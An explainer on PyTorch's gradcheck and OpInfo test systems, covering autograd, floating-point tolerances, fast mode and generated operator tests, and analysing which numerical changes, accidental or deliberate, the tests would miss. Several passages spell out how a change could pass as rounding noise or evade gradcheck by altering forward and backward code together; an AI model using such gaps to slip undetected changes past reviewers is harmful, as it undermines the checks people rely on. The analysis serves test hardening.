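# PyTorch's gradcheck and OpInfo tests, and the numerical changes they would miss

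## How PyTorch computes, and what a numerical test compares

PyTorch is an open-source library for computing with large arrays of numbers and differentiating those computations. Researchers and companies use it to build and train neural networks. Facebook, now Meta, released it publicly in January 2017, and the Linux Foundation has hosted the project since 2022. Much machine learning runs on PyTorch, so a mistake in its arithmetic can affect many models.

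A silent error is a wrong numerical result that comes without a crash or warning. A person who trains a model on slightly wrong arithmetic may notice only that the model learns less well than expected. PyTorch's developers use two testing systems, among other safeguards, to catch silent errors. The function gradcheck compares the library's derivatives with estimates made by changing the inputs slightly. OpInfo is a registry whose entries describe how to test each mathematical function, so that PyTorch can generate thousands of tests from them. Which errors these systems miss, whether by accident or because someone arranged it, depends on how the library computes.

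### Tensors, operators and kernels

The basic object in PyTorch is the tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. A tensor also records its size, the device that holds it (such as a CPU or an Nvidia GPU), its dtype (the number format of its elements), and its strides. Memory is one long row of slots, and each stride is the number of slots to move when the corresponding index goes up by one. A table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), stored row by row, has strides 2 and 1. The element in row 1, column 0 (counting from zero) is therefore at slot 1·2 + 0·1 = 2, which holds the 3. PyTorch transposes the table by swapping its strides, without moving any numbers. The result is a non-contiguous tensor, meaning that its elements are not in the default order in memory, and code that reads or writes it has to follow the strides to get the right answer.

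An operator is one tensor function in PyTorch, such as matrix multiplication or exp. A kernel is the code that runs an operator on one kind of device, often for one number format (dtype). *PyTorch internals* (ezyang, 2019), by the PyTorch developer Edward Yang, explains that every call to matrix multiplication first picks an implementation by device and layout, since a CPU and a GPU need quite different code, and then by dtype, since multiplying integers takes different code from multiplying fractions.

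The dispatcher, which ezyang (2020) calls "just a glorified if statement" in *Let's talk about the PyTorch dispatcher*, makes the first choice. *How Does the Dispatcher Work?* (Orenstein, 2026) explains that each tensor carries a set of dispatch keys, which are labels such as CPU, CUDA (Nvidia's GPU platform) or Autograd. The surrounding program can add keys to the set, and PyTorch removes those it is already handling. It then runs the code for the highest-priority key left, which either computes the result or passes the call further down. Autocast is one such layer. Inside a block where the programmer has switched it on, it converts the inputs of a matrix multiplication to a 16-bit format for speed and the inputs of a sum to a 32-bit format for accuracy, without any change to the line of Python that calls the operation.

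The file native_functions.yaml records which code PyTorch runs for each operator on each device. Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, looked up the entry for addcmul, which multiplies two tensors and adds the product to a third. The CPU and Nvidia GPUs share one function, while Apple's GPUs use a separately written one.

Below PyTorch, the libraries that do the heavy arithmetic on a GPU also choose which program to run. Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that they follow fixed rules based on the tensors' shapes, their dtype and the library version, so processing more examples at once can change which program runs. The same expression for a matrix product can therefore run many different programs, and a test that evaluates it on two small 32-bit matrices on a CPU checks only one of them.

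### Gradients

Training a neural network requires the gradient, which is the derivative of the network's error with respect to each of its parameters. PyTorch computes gradients by reverse-mode automatic differentiation. It records every operator it executes while the program runs forward, then goes through the record backwards from the result, applying the chain rule at each step.

*Overview of PyTorch Autograd Engine* (PyTorch, 2021) uses the function log(x₁x₂)·sin(x₂) at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.75. In the forward pass, PyTorch computes the product x₁x₂ = 0.375, its logarithm y₁ = −0.981, the sine y₂ = 0.682, and the result y₁y₂ = −0.669. The backward pass starts from 1, the derivative of the result with respect to itself. The final multiplication gives gradients of 0.682 for y₁ and −0.981 for y₂. PyTorch then divides the gradient for y₁ by the logarithm's input, which gives 0.682 / 0.375 =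 1.818 for the product x₁x₂. It multiplies this by the other factor in the product to get 1.818 · 0.75 = 1.363 for x₁ and 1.818 · 0.5 = 0.909 for x₂. But x₂ also went into the sine, and that path contributes −0.981 · cos(0.75) = −0.718, so the total gradient for x₂ is 0.191.

The same calculation can be written as a vector times a matrix. The Jacobian J of a function with several inputs and outputs is the matrix of all its partial derivatives, with ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ in row i and column j. For the step from (x₁, x₂) to (y₁, y₂), its rows are (1/x₁, 1/x₂) and (0, cos x₂), which here equal (2, 1.333) and (0, 0.732). The vector v = (0.682, −0.981) holds the gradients already computed with respect to y₁ and y₂. Multiplying J by this vector from the left, vᵀJ, gives (1.363, 0.191) again. This is the vector-Jacobian product, which PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* writes as Jᵀ·v, with the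 same numerical result.

PyTorch never builds the full Jacobian, because for an operator that turns a million numbers into a million others, it would have a trillion entries. Instead, each operator has a backward formula, a hand-written or generated rule that computes the vector-Jacobian product directly. For the logarithm, the rule in PyTorch's file of derivatives amounts to dividing the incoming gradient by the input, which is the step above.

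The forward kernel and the backward formula are separate pieces of code, so an error in the backward formula leaves every forward result correct. A test that checks only outputs will pass, even though the network will train incorrectly.

### Why correct kernels disagree

Kernels are hard to compare because correct ones often don't agree to the last digit. A floating-point format can represent only some numbers, so nearly every arithmetic step rounds, and the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural-network training, the next number above 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Both orders are valid, and a GPU may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes where a CPU adds from one end to the other.

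Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, had to remove every difference of this sort so that outsiders could recompute any step of a language model's training, bit for bit, on other hardware. The order of summation was one such difference. Another was whether a·b + c is rounded once or twice, which can vary with the compiler and the device. Apple's GPUs also replace the smallest numbers with zero, while CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default. Cankaya found another cause in the special circuits that Nvidia uses for exponentials and reciprocals, whose results can differ from the correctly rounded ones by up to two units in the last binary place.

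PyTorch therefore doesn't guarantee identical bits across releases, individual commits or platforms, according to *Numerical accuracy* (2026), a note in its documentation. It also doesn't guarantee that multiplying two matrices alone gives the same bits as multiplying them as part of a batch. Some of the accepted differences are much larger than a change in the last digit. On recent Nvidia GPUs, convolutions on 32-bit tensors may by default use only the first 10 bits of each input's mantissa, the part of a floating-point number that holds its digits. The corresponding mode on AMD's MI300 rounds down as it adds, so its matrix products have a small negative bias that Nvidia's don't.

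Little of this is random. When Cankaya held hardware and software fixed, language models gave bit-identical results on every run, except with certain kernels for integer-compressed models. Those kernels add partial sums in whatever order the sums arrive. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) warns that this kind of run-to-run variation can seriously weaken correctness testing.

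The gaps widen when conditions differ. In Cankaya's measurements, major updates to the kernel libraries changed the models' intermediate values by 1 to 5 percent. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) examined 16-bit formats across GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes, and treats 32-bit arithmetic as an effective remedy for the resulting errors. A developer who sees results shift after an update cannot tell from the shift alone whether anything is wrong.

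### The acceptance rule

Tests therefore accept a result that is close enough. The comparison function in PyTorch's *torch.testing*, the library's public testing module, counts a computed value a as matching an expected value b when

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|

atol sets the absolute part of the tolerance, and rtol sets the relative part, which grows with the magnitude of the expected value. The rule applies to each tensor element separately. An infinity matches only the same infinity, and NaN (not a number) matches nothing unless the tester allows it. If the tester sets no tolerances, PyTorch picks them by dtype. The last two columns follow from the rule.

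| dtype | rtol | atol | allowed difference at b = 1 | allowed difference at b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1e-7 | 1e-7 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000101 |
| float32 | 1.3e-6 | 1e-5 | 0.0000113 | 0.00014 |
| float16 | 1e-3 | 1e-5 | 0.00101 | 0.10001 |
| bfloat16 | 1.6e-2 | 1e-5 | 0.01601 | 1.60001 |

The bfloat16 row has a large relative tolerance because the format is coarse. The gap between 1 and the next number it can represent is about 0.0078, so the tolerance covers only two such gaps. The float64 row is far looser by that measure, with a relative tolerance that spans some 450 million gaps. A comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.testing._comparison* refers readers to an analysis of tolerances that used logs of the library's own tests. Testers can set stricter values, and the documentation shows how to require exact equality.

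When the correct answer is near zero, only atol matters. In float32, float16 and bfloat16, a computed 0 passes when the correct answer is 0.000005, a relative error of 100%. A lower atol, or inputs that produce larger answers, would catch this. The test also compares each element separately, so it doesn't distinguish small errors that all have the same sign from errors that cancel out. Averaging the signed errors over many elements would reveal the difference.

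### Input, second source of truth, tolerance

A numerical test needs an input to run the operator on, a reference result to compare the output with, and a tolerance. The test misses a change to the code if the input doesn't trigger the change, the reference result changes in the same way, or the tolerance is larger than the resulting difference.

A test can catch a numerical change only if its inputs trigger the affected case. PyTorch's helper for making test tensors draws floating-point values between −9 and 9 by default and lays them out contiguously. Such values would never trigger the overflow described in the documentation on numerical accuracy. In that example, the length of the float32 vector (1e20, 1e20) is computed as infinity because the squares overflow, although the true length, about 1.4e20, fits in float32. The helper can produce a wider range of values or a non-contiguous tensor,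 but only if the test writer requests it.

The second source of truth can be a kernel on another device, a calculation in higher precision, a different library such as NumPy, or, for gradients, an estimate from finite differences. It is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the code being tested. The CPU and Nvidia GPUs share a function for addcmul, so a fault in that function would produce the same wrong answer on both devices, and comparing them would not reveal it. A comparison with NumPy would avoid this problem.

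An error of 1 percent in a result near 1 passes at the default tolerance for bfloat16 and fails at every other default in the table. Repeating the test in float32 helps only where both formats run the same code, so it would miss a fault in a kernel that handles only bfloat16. A better test would compare the bfloat16 results with a float32 calculation on the same inputs and examine how the errors are distributed.

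### Accidental and deliberate changes

PyTorch's developers built these tests to catch one another's mistakes. *Understanding PyTorch's Test Infrastructure* is PyTorch's guide for contributors who want to find out why a test has failed. It attributes failures that occur only on the project's servers to differences in environment, tests that interfere with one another, assumptions about how the work is split up, and numerical precision, and it does not mention hostile contributors.

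The bug that Simon traced, in which two operators on Apple's GPUs failed to update non-contiguous tensors, was accidental, so nobody had designed it to evade the tests. Someone who wanted to alter results deliberately could read the tests first, since they are public. Accidental bugs are therefore a limited guide to deliberate changes. Still, if an accidental error got past a set of tests, a deliberate change with the same numerical effect would have too, because the tests compare only numbers.

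A test suite that catches most accidental bugs may do much worse against someone who has looked for the cases it misses. The record of accidental bugs is also limited to those that somebody eventually noticed. Unlike an accidental bug, a deliberate change has to produce an effect its maker wants and get past a reviewer who asks what the code is for. It is hard to say how much these requirements help, and counting ordinary bugs will not answer the question.

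So far, the concern has mostly been about people who run models, not those who write the library. Donaghy and colleagues argue that training nobody can reproduce exactly leaves room for undisclosed data, biases or backdoors. Cankaya argues that accepted rounding noise could hide unreported changes to software. The same problem applies to the library, because when a difference is small enough to pass for rounding, its size doesn't show what caused it.

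## Gradcheck: comparing gradient formulas with finite differences

Gradcheck tests whether a backward formula matches its forward function. Using only the forward code, it estimates the function's slope at a point by moving the input slightly and measuring how much the output changes. It then computes the same slope with the backward formula and raises an error if the two differ by more than a tolerance. Nobody has to supply the correct gradient in advance, so the check works on any differentiable operator, including one that a user has just written.

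### Building the Jacobian twice

By default, as PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) sets out, gradcheck fills in the whole Jacobian in two ways. For the numerical version it takes a single element of the input, runs the function once with that element raised by a small amount eps and once with it lowered by eps, and computes the central difference

(f(x + eps) − f(x − eps)) / (2·eps)

Gradcheck then restores the element and moves on to the next. The two runs for each element give one column of the Jacobian, which estimates how that element affects every output. Stepping to both sides is more accurate than stepping to one. For example, the slope of f(x) = x³ at x = 2 is 12. The one-sided estimate, (f(x + eps) − f(x)) / eps, is 12 + 6·eps + eps², while the central difference is 12 + eps².

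Gradcheck computes the analytical Jacobian J with backward passes. A backward pass started from a vector v computes vᵀJ, so a v with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else gives one row of J. Gradcheck runs one such pass for each output element to get all the rows.

For a function with outputs log(x₁x₂) and sin(x₂) at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.75, perturbing x₁ gives the first column of the numerical Jacobian, (2, 0), and perturbing x₂ gives the second, (1.333, 0.732). A backward pass from v = (1, 0) gives the first row of the analytical Jacobian, (2, 1.333), and one from v = (0, 1) gives the second, (0, 0.732), so the two matrices agree. If the backward formula for the logarithm left out the division by the input, the first analytical row would be (0.75, 0.5), and gradcheck would report the mismatch.

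Gradcheck compares the two matrices entry by entry under the same rule as torch.testing, with the numerical entry as the expected value. PyTorch's reference page, *torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck*, lists the defaults as eps = 1e-6, atol = 1e-5 and rtol = 1e-3. For x³ at x = 2, the backward formula 3x² gives 12, and in float64 the central difference gives 12 to within a few billionths. Gradcheck accepts a difference of up to 0.00001 + 0.001·12 = 0.01201, so it would pass a backward formula that returned 12.01 and fail one that returned 12.02.

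This relative tolerance is 10,000 times PyTorch's usual one for float64, and far larger than x³ needs. With both tolerances set to 1e-7, gradcheck would still accept the correct formula and would reject any error above 0.0000013. The default is presumably larger to allow for functions that curve more sharply and for long computations that accumulate more rounding error.

Whether an error of 0.1 percent matters depends on how often it recurs. In plain gradient descent, a gradient that is 0.1 percent too large throughout has the same effect as a learning rate 0.1 percent higher, which hardly anyone would notice. But if the gradient passes through the same faulty operator once in each of 100 layers, the chain rule multiplies the errors together, and the first layer's gradient is off by a factor of 1.001 to the power of 100, or about 1.105. Gradcheck would reject the whole stack of layers, even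 though it would accept the single operator.

As with forward results, only atol matters where the expected value is nearly zero. The slope of exp at −12 is about 0.000006, so a backward formula that returned 0 there would pass. If the formula were wrong only for very negative inputs, gradcheck would need a lower atol to catch it.

### Why the defaults need float64

The central difference divides by 0.000002, which multiplies any rounding error in the function's results by 500,000. Float64 is precise enough to tolerate this, but float32 is not. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.gradcheck* shows that gradcheck moves the input in the input's own dtype and then divides by the nominal 2·eps. Float32 numbers just above 2 are 0.00000024 apart, so an input of 2 moves up to 2.00000095 instead of 2.000001. It moves down to 1.99999905 instead of 1.999999. The input therefore moves slightly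 less than intended, but gradcheck still divides by the full 0.000002.

| x³ at x = 2, eps = 0.000001 | float64 | float32 |
|---|---|---|
| x + eps as stored | 2.000001 | 2.00000095 |
| f(x + eps) − f(x − eps) | 0.000024 | 0.0000229 |
| numerical slope | 12.00000000 | 11.444 |
| accepted difference | 0.01201 | 0.01145 |
| actual difference from 12 | a few billionths at most | 0.556 |

The correct formula therefore fails in float32, by nearly fifty times the tolerance. All of the error here comes from rounding the inputs, because rounding the cubes of these numbers happens to add none. At most other points, rounding the outputs would add more error.

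A tester can work around this in float32 with a larger eps. At eps = 0.001, the float32 estimate for x³ is within 0.001 of 12, so the right formula passes. But the error from the function's curvature grows with the square of eps, so it becomes a million times larger and may make the test fail for a sharply bending function. Raising the tolerance to 5 percent would also make the test pass, but it would let through backward formulas that are 5 percent wrong.

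Gradcheck's defaults are designed for double precision (float64), and it prints a warning if an input that needs a gradient has lower precision. PyTorch's own operator tests run gradcheck only in float64 and its complex counterpart, according to *test ops gradients*.

*Why does gradcheck fail for floats?*, a thread on PyTorch's user forum, describes a home-made convolution layer that failed gradcheck in float32. The layer's outputs and input gradients always matched those of PyTorch's own layer, but its weight gradients were slightly off. On a tensor with 512 channels of 128 by 256 values, the average error reached 0.01 per element or more. Switching to float64 largely removed the discrepancy, and a user replied that 32-bit numbers usually lack the precision for numerical gradient checks. The thread doesn't explain why only the weight gradients were off. A likely reason is that each weight's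 gradient is a sum over every position in the image, 32,768 of them here, so it accumulates much more rounding error.

That layer's author couldn't tell a bug from rounding error in float32, but the difference was fairly clear in float64. However, a float64 run is little evidence of whether a separate 16-bit kernel used for training is correct.

### Fast mode

The default algorithm is slow. To check the product of two 10-by-10 matrices, gradcheck perturbs each of the 200 input elements twice, running the multiplication 400 times. It also runs a backward pass twice for each of the 100 output elements to look for nondeterminism.

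Fast mode compares one number instead of two matrices. Gradcheck draws a random vector u with one entry per input element and a random vector v with one entry per output element, and computes vᵀJu in two ways. For the numerical value it moves all the input elements at once, in proportion to u:

Ju ≈ (f(x + u·eps) − f(x − u·eps)) / (2·eps)

Fast mode then multiplies the result, Ju, by v. For the analytical value, it runs a backward pass from v to get vᵀJ and multiplies that by u. In the example with the logarithm and the sine, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6) give Ju = (2.267, 0.585) and vᵀJ = (1.6, 1.506). Both calculations give 2.165. For the matrix product, fast mode needs four forward runs, two for each input matrix, and two backward passes.

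Fast mode also needs a different absolute tolerance. In the default mode, every entry of J may be off by atol. If every entry were off by exactly that much, vᵀJu would be off by atol·(Σvᵢ)·(Σuⱼ). PyTorch uses this as the absolute tolerance in fast mode and leaves rtol unchanged. The product of the sums is always positive because gradcheck draws the entries of u and v between 0 and 1, then scales each vector to length 1.

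Fast mode can miss errors that the default mode catches, because it pools the small tolerances for each entry into one tolerance for the whole matrix. For a function with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the Jacobian has 10,000 entries. An error in just one of them must reach about 10,000·0.00001 = 0.1, if its vᵢuⱼ is of average size, before it exceeds even the absolute part of the tolerance. In the default mode, an error of 0.00002 in an entry that should be zero fails the test. PyTorch describes fast mode as a speed-up that does not affect correctness, on the ground that the single number represents the matrix well enough to catch any discrepancy. That would be true with exact arithmetic and no tolerance, because two different Jacobians give the same number for almost no choice of random vectors.

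The relative tolerance has a similar effect. PyTorch's *Implement faster gradcheck but not enabled for most things*, the message that accompanied the new code, includes a sample failure. The true Jacobian is a 4-by-4 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the faulty backward formula adds 0.01 to every entry. The two numbers that fast mode compares were 0.9195 and 0.9389. They differ by 0.0194, and the tolerance was about 0.0009, so fast mode caught the error. If the error had been 0.0001 in every entry, the numbers would have differed by 0.0002, and fast mode would have accepted the formula. The default mode would have rejected it, because twelve of the sixteen entries should be zero and the 1s on the diagonal don't raise the tolerance for those entries.

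Most mistakes in a backward formula are not of this kind. For example, a missing factor of 2 halves every entry of J, and therefore vᵀJu, so fast mode catches it about as well as the default does.

Fast mode can also fail a correct gradient formula. If large positive and negative entries of J cancel in the sum, vᵀJu is close to zero and the relative tolerance allows little error, but the errors in the individual entries may not cancel. When fast mode fails, gradcheck therefore rebuilds and prints the full matrices, and it adds a note if they agree closely enough to have passed.

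Before PyTorch's developers made fast mode the default for their own tests, they added a job that ran the tests in slow mode three times a day (*Add new scheduled job to circle-ci workflow*). They then switched fast mode on for real inputs and outputs, with a few exceptions. *Enable fast gradcheck for real inputs and outputs* lists cumprod, the running product, as an operator for which they had to switch it off again because of numerical precision. An error that only slow mode can catch would therefore show up at the next scheduled run, some hours after the change that caused it.

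The slow gradcheck job takes hours to run and doesn't fully check every test. PyTorch's *Run slow gradcheck on the newer G5 runner* reports that moving the job to newer GPU machines cut its total running time across four machines from 14 hours 45 minutes to 11 hours 45 minutes. At one point the job had stopped running because of timeouts, and PyTorch's *Split out forward AD tests from test_ops_gradients and reenable slow gradcheck CI* restored it. One large test of layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a common mean and spread, timed out so often that PyTorch's *Always use fast gradcheck for LayerNorm 3d_no_affine_large_feature* permanently switched it to fast mode. The entry-by-entry comparison therefore never runs for that test, and adding a smaller version would be the obvious way to restore it.

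### Second derivatives, complex numbers and forward mode

Some training methods penalise large gradients, which requires differentiating the gradient itself. The function gradgradcheck tests this second differentiation. It treats the backward pass as a function, F(x, v) = vᵀJ(x), and runs gradcheck on F. For x³, F(x, v) = 3x²v. At x = 2 and v = 0.5, the slope of F is 6xv = 6 with respect to x and 3x² = 12 with respect to v. Gradcheck estimates both slopes by changing x and v slightly and rerunning the backward formula, then compares them with the derivatives that PyTorch computes for that formula.

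Gradgradcheck doesn't test whether the first derivative is correct. If the backward formula for x³ were wrongly written as 2x²v, PyTorch would still differentiate that formula correctly, the result would match finite differences of the same formula, and gradgradcheck would pass. Ordinary gradcheck would fail, because at x = 2 and v = 1 the formula gives 8 while finite differences of x³ give about 12. An operator therefore needs both tests.

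For complex inputs, gradcheck perturbs the real and imaginary parts of each element separately. For a real-valued function y of z = a + ib, it combines the two slopes as ∂y/∂a + i·∂y/∂b. PyTorch's backward pass returns this same quantity, which is twice the conjugate Wirtinger derivative. For y = |z|² = a² + b² at z = 3 + 4i, the slopes are 6 and 8, so the gradient is 6 + 8i, which points directly away from zero, the direction in which |z|² grows fastest.

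PyTorch assumes that every computation it differentiates ends in a real number, such as a network's error, so the gradient of a complex output has no clear meaning. Gradcheck therefore tests the output's real and imaginary parts as two real functions. Fast mode also has a complex version, which uses separate random directions for the real and imaginary parts. It needs two central differences per input tensor, whereas a single complex direction would need four. According to gradcheck's reference page, fast mode supports only real functions, but the source code contains the complex version.

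PyTorch can also differentiate in forward mode, which computes Ju alongside the ordinary results instead of going back through a record afterwards. Forward mode has its own formulas, which gradcheck tests only if the caller requests it. The comparison is the same, except that the analytical Jacobian is computed column by column, like the numerical one. In fast mode, the forward test compares the vectors Ju element by element, without using v, so it combines errors across the inputs but not across the outputs.

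### Repeated runs and zero gradients

Besides comparing the two Jacobians, gradcheck runs each backward pass twice on the same input and by default requires identical results. Callers can allow a small difference by setting nondet_tol. PyTorch's *Allow nondet_tol for nondeterminism in gradcheck and gradgradcheck* introduced this setting because the strict rule made some tests fail intermittently.

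If a backward pass with a single output went wrong once in a hundred runs, comparing two runs would reveal it about 2 percent of the time, so a tester who suspects such a fault needs many more runs. The setting also causes a problem with second derivatives, because a run-to-run difference of a billionth in the gradient, divided by 2·eps, becomes an error of 0.0005 in the estimated second derivative. Some operators on PyTorch's GPU backend have no deterministic version, and the developers encountered several, including padding and interpolation, when they switched on fast mode.

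Another default check runs the backward pass with v set to zeros and requires the result to be all zeros. It catches backward formulas that ignore the incoming gradient. For x³ at x = 2, such a formula would return 12 for every v, which is correct only when v is 1, because the chain rule requires 12v.

### Kinks and shared memory

Finite differences assume that the function is smooth within eps of the tested point. ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, has a kink at 0. The central difference there is (eps − 0) / (2·eps) = 0.5, while PyTorch's backward formula returns 0. Gradcheck fails, though neither value is a mistake, and PyTorch's documentation warns of this. Gradcheck also fails very close to the kink. At x = 0.0000003, the true slope is 1, but the lower step crosses the kink, so the estimate is 0.65.

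Test writers can avoid such failures by choosing inputs away from the kink, but this leaves the gradient at the kink unchecked. Real networks often evaluate the gradient there, because the output of a ReLU contains many exact zeros and padding adds more. A separate test can check that the gradient at 0 equals the documented value, without using finite differences.

Tensors whose elements share memory cause a different problem. PyTorch can make one stored number appear as three elements by setting a stride to 0, so that each step along the tensor reads the same memory location. Suppose the stored number is 2 and the function adds up the squares of the three elements. The gradient for each element is 4, but when gradcheck changes one element it changes all three, so its estimate is 12. Gradcheck therefore rejects inputs with a stride of 0, with an error message advising the caller to copy the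 input into ordinary memory first. It doesn't reject other kinds of overlap, such as sliding windows over the same row of numbers, so in those cases it will probably fail a correct formula. A comment in the code marks this as work still to do.

Copying the input solves the numerical problem, but the operator then never runs on the unusual layout. To cover that layout, a tester can pass gradcheck the single stored number and create the three elements from it inside the function under test. Changing the number by eps then correctly changes all three elements, and both methods give 12.

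### Whole models

A neural network is a function, so gradcheck can also test a complete model. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a library that runs 18 quick checks on a PyTorch model and a single batch of data before training starts. One check, which the user has to request, makes a float64 copy of the model and compares the copy's analytical and numerical gradients. This gives a meaningful result even if the user's model is in float32, but it tests the float64 kernels rather than the float32 ones.

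Gwardys wrote 20 small programs with typical silent bugs, one of them a custom backward formula with a missing factor. The library reported that program as faulty. An older set of checks, a short trial run, a monitor that looks for symptoms during training, and the common test of whether the model can memorise one batch all missed the bug. They were unlikely to catch it, because a gradient that is wrong by a constant factor still points in a useful direction and the model's error still falls. Gradcheck is the only one of the 18 checks that compares gradients with finite differences.

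This is a single bug, written by the tool's author. In a larger test, the library detected 78 percent of injected bugs in 191 previously unseen models, but that result has no bearing on gradcheck because none of the 17 kinds of injected bug produced a finite gradient of the wrong size. Gwardys also looked at bugs reported by other people and found that a test on one model and one batch could catch only 3 of 28 from Stack Overflow and 3 of 18 from a published collection of silent training errors. Most of the other silent bugs were in places such as the training loop, the data handling or PyTorch itself.

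### Agreement between the two passes

When gradcheck passes, the forward code and the backward formula agree near the tested points, to within the tolerance. The forward function may still be the wrong function. Finite differences measure the slope of whatever the forward code computes, so if that code is wrong, the numerical Jacobian is the Jacobian of the wrong function. The results for x³ at x = 2 would be:

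| forward code | backward formula | numerical slope | analytical slope | gradcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 12 | 12 | passes |
| x³ | 3.03x² | 12 | 12.12 | fails |
| 1.01x³ | 3x² | 12.12 | 12 | fails |
| 1.01x³ | 3.03x² | 12.12 | 12.12 | passes |
| x³ + 1 | 3x² | 12 | 12 | passes |

A 1 percent error in only the forward or backward pass is ten times gradcheck's tolerance. If both passes have the same error, gradcheck cannot detect it, even at 50 percent. Gradcheck also cannot detect a constant added only in the forward code, because the constant does not change the slope.

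A single mistake can make the forward and backward passes wrong in matching ways. The derivative of exp is exp, so PyTorch's backward formula multiplies the incoming gradient by the stored forward result. If a faulty kernel made every result of exp 1 percent too large, the gradient would also be 1 percent too large, so it would still match the finite differences and gradcheck would pass. Some operators have no backward formula of their own. PyTorch writes them as a sequence of simpler operators and differentiates those, so any mistake in the sequence carries over to the gradient.

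Gradcheck would detect a deliberate change to a backward formula if the effect at some tested point exceeded the tolerance, but not a change that redefined the function and its gradient together, whatever its size. Comparing the forward results with an independent implementation, such as NumPy's, would catch both the factor of 1.01 and the added constant, since the usual float64 tolerance for that comparison is about one part in ten million. Once that comparison has shown that the forward function is correct, agreement between the forward and backward passes does imply a correct gradient, at the inputs and in the dtypes that both tests use.

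## OpInfo: one registry entry, many generated tests

For some operators, OpInfo can supply an independent result to check against, which gradcheck lacks. Each registry entry describes one operator: the dtypes it accepts, how to make valid inputs, where to get a trusted result, and which tests it currently fails. PyTorch combines the entries with general test templates, so a developer can write a test once and run it on hundreds of operators.

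### Why PyTorch has a registry

PyTorch's developers introduced OpInfo in 2020. Before then, anyone writing even a simple test over many operators had to collect facts about each operator by hand and write a custom test generator, according to *Adds list of operator-related information for testing*, the message that accompanied the first OpInfo code. The first registry had only two entries, for cos and cosh, and one test, which called each operator with every dtype not listed in its entry and checked that each call raised an error.

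A contributor who adds an operator writes one registry entry, and the existing test templates then run on it, so they don't have to know how to test it with PyTorch's compilers or forward-mode differentiation. A new template likewise runs on the operators already in the registry.

In *torch/testing/_internal/opinfo/core.py*, which defines the entry format, PyTorch's developers warn that writing an entry usually doesn't verify that the operator is correct. An entry always gives a template what it needs to call the operator, but not always the correct result to compare against. The developers therefore still ask for hand-written tests of most new operators. Some operators have no entry.

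### The entry for linalg.cross

The operator linalg.cross computes the cross product of vectors with three elements. The first element of a × b is a₂b₃ − a₃b₂, and the other two follow the same pattern. Its entry, in PyTorch's *torch/testing/_internal/opinfo/definitions/linalg.py*, is about twenty lines long, and these are the main fields:

| field | value for linalg.cross | use in the tests |
|---|---|---|
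| dtypes | five integer formats, float16, bfloat16, float32, float64, two complex formats | determines which tests PyTorch generates |
| sample_inputs_func | a function that makes three sample inputs | provides the arguments for most tests |
| ref | NumPy's cross product | provides the expected result |
| error_inputs_func | a function that makes four invalid calls | each call must raise the listed error |
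| supports_out | true | the caller may provide the tensor for the result |
| supports_forward_ad | true | adds tests of forward-mode derivatives |
| skips | one test, on Apple GPUs | stops that test from running |

Each sample input is a complete set of arguments. For linalg.cross, one sample has five vectors in each tensor, another has 25 in each tensor with the vectors along the middle dimension, and the last pairs a single vector with five others. The invalid calls include vectors of length 2.

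The entry leaves many other fields at their defaults. The defaults mark an operator as supporting first and second derivatives, for example. Other fields can switch an operator to gradcheck's fast mode, allow small differences between repeated backward passes, or list separate dtypes for the backward pass.

A sample input can also carry a function that processes the operator's output before gradcheck tests it. Some operators need this because the same input has several correct outputs. For example, the singular value decomposition splits a matrix into three simpler ones, and some of their columns can change sign, so the function takes absolute values or combines the parts to remove the ambiguity. The tests then can't detect an error that affects only what the function discards.

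### How the tests get their names

A test template is a Python method that takes a device, a dtype and an operator. Its @ops decorator lists the OpInfo entries to use and can restrict the dtypes. When Python imports the test file, PyTorch creates a separate test for every permitted combination and names it by joining the names of the template, operator, device and dtype.

The template test_noncontiguous_samples, for instance, allows float32, int64 and complex64. The entry for linalg.cross lists all three, so one of the resulting tests on a CPU is

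test_noncontiguous_samples_linalg_cross_cpu_float32

and the other two end in int64 and complex64. PyTorch also makes a copy of the surrounding class for each kind of device, such as TestCommonCPU and TestCommonCUDA. A contributor who tries to run the template under its original name may find no tests, so PyTorch recommends filtering by part of the generated name, such as linalg_cross.

A reviewer can also use the test names to check which dtypes are tested. If no name for a given template and operator ends in bfloat16, that template doesn't test the operator in bfloat16, even if the entry lists it.

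### What the tests compare

Most of the general templates are in PyTorch's *test_ops.py*, and those for first and second derivatives are in PyTorch's *test_ops_gradients.py*. In PyTorch 2.6, the main ones are:

| template | what it compares | dtypes |
|---|---|---|
| test_numpy_ref | the operator's result with the entry's reference | float64, int64, complex128 |
| test_python_ref | the operator's result with a second implementation in Python | all that the reference supports |
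| test_variant_consistency_eager | different ways of calling the operator | float32, complex64 |
| test_out | a new result with one written into the caller's tensor | one, preferably float32 |
| test_noncontiguous_samples | results and gradients for contiguous and non-contiguous inputs | float32, int64, complex64 |
| test_dtypes | the dtypes in the entry with those that run without an error | almost all |
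| test_fn_grad | the backward formula with finite differences | float64, complex128 |
| test_fn_gradgrad | second derivatives with finite differences | float64, complex128 |

The Python references have their own registry. The other seven templates produce 14 tests for linalg.cross on a CPU. Only one of these, test_dtypes, runs the operator in bfloat16, and it doesn't check the output values, so a bfloat16 kernel that returned only zeros would pass all 14.

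A separate template runs the operator on complex numbers with 16-bit parts and again in complex64, then compares the two results. Comparing float16 and bfloat16 results against float32 in the same way would narrow the gap, but TestCommon, the main class in test_ops.py, doesn't do this.

The variants in test_variant_consistency_eager are the different ways to call one operator. A programmer can add tensors with torch.add(a, b), the method a.add(b), the expression a + b, or a.add_(b), which overwrites a. The test treats the first form as correct and compares the others with it. It also compares gradients, but only for the first input and only if the operator returns a single tensor.

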